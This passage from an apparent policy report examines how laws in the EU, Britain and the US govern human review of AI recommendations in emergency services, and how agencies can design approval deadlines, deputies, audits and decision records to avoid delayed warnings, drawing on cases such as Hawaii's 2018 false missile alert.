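These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including dispatch, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, so a hospital's sepsis alarm may come under the rules eight months after ambulance dispatch software.

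Software already in use has longer to comply. A firm that installs its dispatch system in one city in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to other cities without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also gives a firm a reason not to redesign a confusing approval screen, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the rules.

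Until then, the Act's main duty on staff skills is its AI literacy rule, which the same amendment weakened. Organisations must take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. The rule binds the organisation that controls the personal data. It can cover a decision to put one caller's ambulance behind another's, but not an alert sent to every phone in a valley, because that is not a decision about an individual.

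In December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed the defence that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank decided. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could refuse to tell her.

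Under the SCHUFA judgment, the reviewer's actual behaviour matters. Copenhagen dispatchers apparently kept questioning callers and reached their own conclusions, so a court would probably find that they made the decisions themselves. Swedish dispatchers usually followed the software, but they often picked the same patient when its choice was hidden, so the agreement rate overstates its influence. Police officers seldom change a VioGén rating, but the equivalent rule for police data is in a separate EU directive. A woman rated by VioGén could argue by analogy that the police draw strongly on the rating, though SCHUFA did not decide that question.

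Under the GDPR, a person can ask for a human to intervene in some automated decisions. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can sometimes extend this by two months. That may be quick enough for a loan, but it is too slow for someone waiting for an ambulance. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the amendment to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

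### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can set out in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

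The same Act allows more automation than before. Organisations may let software take significant decisions alone if they tell the person affected and allow them to object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, including health data, and an ambulance service would have to meet these if it wanted software to rank callers without a dispatcher.

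A test of meaningful involvement can push reviewers to work slowly. A dispatcher who approves the software's ranking in three seconds may be right to do so, but leaves little proof of having thought about it. Spending five minutes on the same ranking would leave a much better record, but the patient would wait five minutes longer. The minister could help by recognising quick approval as meaningful if the dispatcher has the training and information to reject a bad ranking.

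Beyond data protection, the government relies on five principles for AI, including safety and accountability, that are not legally binding. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in governing or using AI in the British public sector, with special-needs education as the case study. They found that national guidance gave local councils too little concrete help. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they need a product changed. A council's emergency planners might have the same difficulty getting a faster approval screen.

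### American federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies may use AI. It calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, and presumes that uses in safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services qualify. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing, staff training, monitoring and suitable human oversight. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

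The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so the National Weather Service has to follow it but the counties that decide on evacuations do not. Even for the Weather Service, the meaning of "principal basis" is open to dispute, since a hurricane forecaster who blends an AI forecast with several others may not be relying principally on any of them. Flood victims cannot sue over a breach, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

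The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. If the US Geological Survey added AI to its earthquake alerts, it could use the waiver to explain why no person approves the alerts.

| Rule | Who has the duty | If the reviewer is slow | Time limit for the decision |
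|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The reviewer breaches nothing, but the agency may answer for poor training or too little authority | None, unless the provider's instructions set one |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation controlling the personal data | No breach of Article 22 | None, but normally one month to answer a request |
| British data law | Organisation controlling the personal data | No breach, and slowness may help to prove involvement | None |
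| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | No stated consequence | None |

A late decision can still break other laws, such as the Spanish criminal law at issue in Valencia or a statutory duty to warn the public.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, has argued that rules like these can do harm even when agencies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green found that the policies shared an assumption that people can spot and correct the software's mistakes, and concluded that the evidence was against it.

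Some of that evidence comes from his own work with Yiling Chen, in which people recruited online used a risk score to help predict whether defendants would reoffend or borrowers would default. The participants could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They were not judges or loan officers, so the result may not hold for professionals. But the Swedish dispatchers were professionals, and their overrides made the software's choices slightly worse on average.

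Green drew two conclusions from this. First, a government can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, so the oversight rule makes a bad system look acceptable. Second, when the system fails, the blame moves from the agency leaders who bought it and the firm that built it to the employee who approved the output. Ji (2026) makes a related point in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that an operator may keep responsibility for a decision while the software changes how attention, confidence and responsibility are distributed.

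Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw only a short profile. Oversight may therefore work where the reviewer has information that the software lacks. For example, a forecaster with a camera on the river is better able to check a flood prediction than a mayor who receives only a map of predicted flooding.

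The evidence on blame is also mixed. Officers who use VioGén answer for its ratings even though the ministry set the weights, which fits Green's account. But the state paid the damages after the killing near Seville. Oversight rules seem more likely to shift discipline and public criticism onto employees than to make them pay compensation.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approved the system. The AI Act includes some of this. Providers must check that a high-risk system complies before selling it, and public bodies must assess its effects, but the Act does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors. In *AllotNet*, a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) cites Green's critique and responds by restricting the software instead of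 trusting the reviewer. The software may build a queue for a person to review but may not reject anyone.

An agency can test its procedure before the storm season, so the months that public approval takes need not delay its response to a flood. Cost is a stronger objection. A small county can't run an experiment on its only duty officer, so it would need a national agency to do the test. If such a requirement kept good forecasting software out of poorer counties, their residents would depend on an official who has less information and is no faster.

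Green was mainly concerned with reviewers who approve too much. His test applies equally well to delay, because an agency that must show its oversight works would have to measure how many correct warnings its reviewers delay, and for how long.

### What the supplier owes

Green's worry that vendors escape blame is less justified in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or property damage can claim from the manufacturer by showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

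The directive makes proof easier in two ways that matter for AI. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 applies, a family might use this second presumption against a provider whose screen hid information the dispatcher needed, although the provider could try to rebut it.

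An official's delay does not reduce the supplier's liability to the victim if a defect also caused the harm. Suppose an alert has to go out by 19:00 to save a household. The software should recommend it at 18:00, but a bug delays the recommendation until 18:40. The official then takes 30 minutes to approve it, so the alert goes out at 19:10, too late to prevent the deaths. It would have gone out in time without the bug, at 18:30, or with instant approval, at 18:40, so both delays caused the deaths. The victims' family could claim the full amount from the supplier, which might then try to recover part of it from the agency under national law.

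If the software correctly recommended the alert at 18:00 and the official waited until 19:10, the family would have to find a defect in something other than the recommendation, such as a notification that made no sound.

The directive may also not cover forecasts published as information. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A flood map on a public website seems closer to the newspaper's advice than to a program installed in a control room, which is clearly a product. Software that a ministry writes for its own use may fall outside the directive too, because the directive covers products supplied or used in a commercial activity. Families would then have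 to claim from the state, as Escarraman's family did.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI liability directive. It would have helped people who have to prove someone's fault, by letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused what the AI did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for late warnings, because the preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then acted or failed to act. The Commission reasoned that the human decision would be no harder to trace than it would be without AI. The exclusion would have covered an official who left a correct flood recommendation waiting.

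## Design of the approval step: deadlines, defaults and records

None of the main oversight laws sets a time limit for reviewers, so each agency decides this when it designs the approval step. It also decides who must answer and whether the warning goes out if no one answers in time.

### When nobody answers

| Design | Error it guards against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person must approve | Acting on a wrong recommendation | The approver is asleep or undecided, and nothing goes out |
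| Veto window | Delay by an absent or hesitant official | A wrong recommendation takes effect because nobody checked it in time |
| Two people must approve | One person's mistake | Either of them can hold up a sound warning |
| A named deputy takes over after a deadline | Delay by one official | The deputy starts late, or both are out of reach |
| Mild message at once, stronger order by a person | Silence while officials check | Officials treat the mild message as enough |

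Suppose a town's software makes 20 flood recommendations a year, four of them correct, and each official is out of reach a tenth of the time. If one official must approve each warning, the town misses a real one about once every two and a half years. If two must approve, it misses nearly twice as many, because either one's absence blocks the warning. If a deputy can step in for one approver, the town misses a real warning only when both are absent, about once every 25 years. With a veto window, warnings go out unless an official stops them, so the town misses none but issues 1.6 needless warnings a year when the official is out of reach. This is still better than approval by one person if, as in the earlier invented example, a missed flood does twenty times the harm of a needless warning.

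The calculation holds only if officials are absent independently of one another. In Kerr County, Texas, one was ill in bed, another was asleep and a third was away on the same night. Bernfeld adds that a phone alarm may not wake a manager, and that a manager who does wake needs time to work out what is happening. He also found that dispatchers trained and permitted to send alerts sometimes ring the emergency manager anyway, because the manager sends them more often. The best deputy is therefore someone already on shift who has practised sending alerts.

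The deadline has to fit the time available. If officials have 20 minutes in total and sending takes two, the first official and the deputy can have nine minutes each. A third person in the chain would cut that to six minutes each.

A mild early message reduces the pressure of these deadlines. Some of the managers Bernfeld interviewed send a warning before they are certain, describing the danger as "reported" and promising more information. But the mild message can also replace the stronger order. In Valencia, the message sent to phones advised people to avoid travelling, when those in garages and on ground floors needed to go upstairs. An agency that sends a mild message automatically should start the deadline for the stronger decision at the same time.

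### Why Hawaii added a second approver

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 began with a drill. At 8:06 a.m., staff at the State Warning Point, which sends the state's alerts around the clock, heard a recorded message simulating a call from the US military. According to *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but one employee took it for a real attack and chose "Missile alert" from a menu that also offered "Test missile alert". When prompted to confirm, he clicked yes.

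The confirmation box could not have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert, because the officer who sent it did so deliberately, believing a missile was coming. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony to a Senate committee for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), McGinnis (2018) pointed out that the drill recording also contained the words "This is not a drill". She reasoned that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since nobody else in the room shared the first officer's belief.

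The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted prepared remarks in which an FCC adviser said that officers did not have to check with a colleague or supervisor. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018) gives a slightly different account, in which some shifts required two people for missile alerts and others did not. The software could not enforce a two-person rule on any shift. Within days the state required two people for both tests and real alerts.

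Waiting for a second approver uses up warning time. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to arrive, and the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that the state would have 12 to 15 minutes to warn people. Neither Oliveira nor McGinnis gives a time for the second sign-off. If the second officer sits at the next desk and needs 30 seconds, the check takes up 3 or 4 percent of the warning time. On the morning of the drill, the day-shift supervisor was out of the room. If a supervisor has to come back from another room and needs three minutes, the check takes up 20 to 25 percent.

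McGinnis recommended the two-person check only for high-impact alerts that reach a large share of the population. That limit is sensible because a false alert to one valley does less harm than one to a whole state, and a county with one person on duty at night could not carry out the check.

The check also works only if the second person can notice something the first one missed. Working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulator, and it may not help two flood officials who read the same forecast. It would be more useful for one official to read the forecast while the other phones someone who can see the river.

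Hawaii's second sign-off does nothing about the other failure that morning, the slow correction. Staff at the warning point knew within about a minute that the alert was false. At 8:13 they cancelled it, which stopped the software from sending it to more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. They had no correction written in advance and wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency before sending one. An official rang the agency at 8:26 without getting through and reached it at 8:30, and the correction went out at 8:45. The correction had waited for an approval that the law did not require. A second person should still check a correction, because calling off a genuine missile warning by mistake would be deadly, but staff can write and approve the text years in advance.

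The employee lost his job, two officials resigned and the agency suspended a third, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Oliveira reported that colleagues had worried about the employee for more than ten years, and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. His managers had left him able to send a statewide alert by himself.

### Climate RADAR's limits and its log

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that combines several of these designs. It turns data on weather, rivers and vulnerable residents into a risk score for each district, and a language model writes advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. The software may act alone if its uncertainty and the possible harm are low enough and it has not reached its message limits. Otherwise it passes the case to an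 operator, along with the evidence.

Three of the limits bear on delay:

- In the first two minutes, a message goes to at most 20 percent of the people at risk, and to more as other data confirm the danger.
- If the estimated risk falls below a set level, the software withdraws or corrects the message within three minutes.
- An operator must approve citywide sirens and the opening of shelters, and the system logs the reason.

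Sending an alert to only a fifth of people at first would have limited the damage from Hawaii's false missile alert, where staff spotted the mistake in under two minutes. In a flash flood, the same cap would leave four in five people waiting, so the first fifth ought to be those nearest the water.

Climate RADAR logs the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. City staff had asked who would be responsible if the advice was wrong, and Lim presents the log as the response to that concern. The log would not show when an operator opened a recommendation or how long it then remained pending, which an inquiry into delay would need to know.

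Lim reports that with Climate RADAR instead of conventional alerts, the share of participants who carried out the recommended action rose from 41.9 to 79.4 percent, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. These figures appear to describe how fast people acted on advice, not how long officials took to approve it.

The margin of error also seems too small for the sample. Lim reports a gain of 37.5 percentage points, with a range of 28.2 to 44.1, from 52 people. If half of them had tried each version once, the range would be about 13 to 62. Even if all 52 had tried both, it would be at least 26 points wide, but Lim's is only 16. A range that narrow needs about 250 answers for each version. Lim labels the result "Pilot + controlled study", so the extra answers may come from the city pilot, but the paper does not name the city or say how many people took part.

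Staff rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5, which Lim attributes to the log. But the pilot changed the wording, the personal advice and the record-keeping together, so the log's contribution is unknown. The work covers two hazards in one city, and its developer ran the evaluation. It justifies a larger trial in which some operators work with the log and others without it.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

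A deadline makes reviewers faster, but a hurried reviewer may accept whatever the software recommends. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested the opposite approach, "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice. One version made participants give their own answer first, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed it only when they asked.

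These designs reduced overreliance, the tendency to follow wrong advice, more than showing participants an explanation did. But participants liked and trusted the more effective designs less. The designs also mostly helped people who already enjoyed demanding thinking. If an agency let its duty officers choose their own screen, they would probably choose the one that protects them least against overreliance.

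Reviewers who form their own view first may also resist good advice, which is a drawback in an emergency. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own view before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, which is encouraging, but only 19 radiologists took part. In a flood, recording a view first would stop some false warnings and some true ones. Whether that helps depends on how often the software is right, as in the earlier formula for when a review is worth its delay.

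*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, with a range of 0.07 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combined result would beat about 41 percent of the results of the better party working alone. Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI but made results worse when the AI was better, as happened with the Swedish dispatchers who overrode their software.

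*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the 2024 analysis using AI agents that find studies, read them and extract the numbers with very little human involvement. It puts the loss at 0.35 standard deviations, with a range of 0.18 to 0.52. This range overlaps heavily with the 2024 range, so the new figure does not show that human-AI combinations have become worse. It does make the 2024 result less likely to be a fluke, although nobody has checked most of the agents' readings by hand.

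Both studies compare each combination of human and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a hard standard, because an agency rarely knows in advance whether its forecaster or its model will do better in the next storm. In small experiments, the better performer will sometimes just have been lucky. A combination that does worse than the better of the two can still do better than the official working alone, which is often the real alternative.

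Reviewers should be asked about things they can see and the software can't. A forecaster who looks at a bridge camera adds useful information, but a hunch based on the same gauges the model uses probably makes the decision worse.

An agency can also choose which decision takes the reviewer more effort. The *Bias in the Loop* experiment suggests that reviewers are more likely to approve a recommendation when changing it takes extra work. For a flood warning, where a missed flood does far more harm than a false alarm, the software should require a reason only when an official postpones the warning. For a low VioGén rating, it should require a reason when an officer accepts the rating.

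### Auditing the reviewer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes correcting individual outputs as they arrive from watching for patterns over weeks and then changing the system or the work around it. Audits of reviewers belong to the second kind, and each of the three measures available for them can mislead.

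| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval speed | Recommendations that sat unopened, or a reviewer who approves every one in two seconds | Whether the quick approvals were right |
| Rate of changes | A shift that never changes anything when others do | Whether the software was right, as VioGén's 95 percent agreement shows |
| Planted cases | How many known errors a reviewer catches, and how long known correct warnings wait | How the same reviewer does in a real storm |

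Planted cases are the strongest test of a reviewer because the right answer is settled beforehand. Planting correct, urgent recommendations matters as much as planting the wrong ones agencies tend to think of, because it shows how long the reviewer delays a warning that should have gone out.

A handful of cases is too few to judge one reviewer. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and a poor one 50 percent, and the pass mark is seven out of ten. The good reviewer would fail 12 percent of the time and the poor one pass 17 percent of the time. With 20 cases and a pass mark of 14, those chances fall to about 9 and 6 percent. Over a year, a whole control room could easily review enough cases to show whether the procedure works, well before there was enough evidence to discipline an individual.

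Planting test cases to check reviewers risks sending a false alert to the public. Hawaii's false alert began as a test on software that could reach every phone in the state. McGinnis recommended separating test and live systems and labelling each more clearly, but reviewers would try harder if a label told them a case was a test. A planted case on an ordinary-looking screen would be more realistic, but it would be safe only if a separate block stopped any message from being sent. An auditor should plant no cases during a real storm, since each one would delay any genuine warning queued behind it.

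*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar counts for AI laboratories: how many decisions were recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result, and how long checking took. It adds that the number of stops "is not a score", and mentions the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A flood reviewer whose bonus depended on the rate of changes could reword harmless messages, and one judged only on speed could approve everything.

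### A record for one flood recommendation

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, wants American agencies to keep a file on each AI system that documents its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and identifying who was responsible for it. He also warns that paperwork can be a burden. Revising a single number in one American air-quality standard took three years and a 200-page preamble. In a flood, the software should fill in the record automatically, and the official should have to type only when postponing or rejecting a recommendation.

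Here is an invented example, for a recommendation to tell people in riverside streets to go upstairs:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Version 4.2, gauge readings up to 17:55, 60 percent chance of flooding by 19:00 |
| Received | 18:00 |
| Opened | 18:04, by the duty officer, whom the record names |
| First decision | 18:07, postponed |
| Reason | "Bridge camera shows low water, waiting for next gauge reading" |
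| Next review | 18:15, and if the officer misses it, a named deputy takes over at 18:17 |
| Opened by the deputy | 18:20, after the officer missed the review |
| Final decision | 18:22, approved by the deputy |
| Sent | 18:24 |
| Person responsible | Duty officer until 18:17, then the deputy |

Suppose the water arrives early, at 18:50, and a man dies in an underground garage. The record shows how the 22 minutes of decision time were spent. The recommendation lay unopened for four minutes, then the officer read it for three and chose to wait for eight. The agency's procedure added a two-minute grace period, after which the deputy took three minutes to open the message and two to decide. An inquiry could question the officer, the agency and the deputy separately about their parts of the delay. The agency, for example, would have to explain why a missed review did not pass to the deputy immediately.

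| Dispute | Does the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the warning reach someone who could act? | Yes, at 18:04. In Valencia, lawyers still argue about 18 emails |
| Who had to decide at 18:18? | Yes, the deputy, so nobody could claim shared command |
| What did the software know at 18:00? | Yes, if the agency has kept version 4.2 and its data, because experts can rerun it |
| Did anyone ask for a warning earlier? | Only if the request went through the system. A suggestion by radio, like the disputed one in Altadena, would be missing unless someone entered it |
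| Did the officer really wait because of the camera? | No. The record shows what the officer typed, though saved pictures could show whether the water looked low |
| Was waiting reasonable? | In part. It shows the officer knew of a 60 percent chance, but a court must still decide what a careful officer would have done |
| Did an adviser press the officer to wait? | No. Messages like those from the Valencia president's chief of staff travel by private phone |
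| Would an earlier warning have saved the man? | No. It gives the time the message left, and nothing about him |

Suppose the man went down to his car at 18:20 and the garage had no phone signal. If the officer had approved the warning at 18:07, it would have gone out at about 18:09, while he was still upstairs. The actual warning went out at 18:24 and never reached him. That makes a strong case against the delay, but it depends on knowing when he went down, which only a neighbour, a door camera or his phone could show.

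A record also has to exist before anyone acts on the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this because a challenge logged afterwards shows that people heard the objection, but not that it could have changed the decision. They add that a record gives an explanation, and that accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a payment or a sanction. If the agency finds that its officers miss one review in three and changes nothing, the log will only document the next late warning.

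The agency must also keep the record for much longer than the six months that the EU's AI Act requires. A few lines of text per recommendation cost almost nothing to store, so the agency could keep them until the time limits for criminal charges and damages claims have passed. It would also have to keep the old model, or nobody could check what that model would have predicted.
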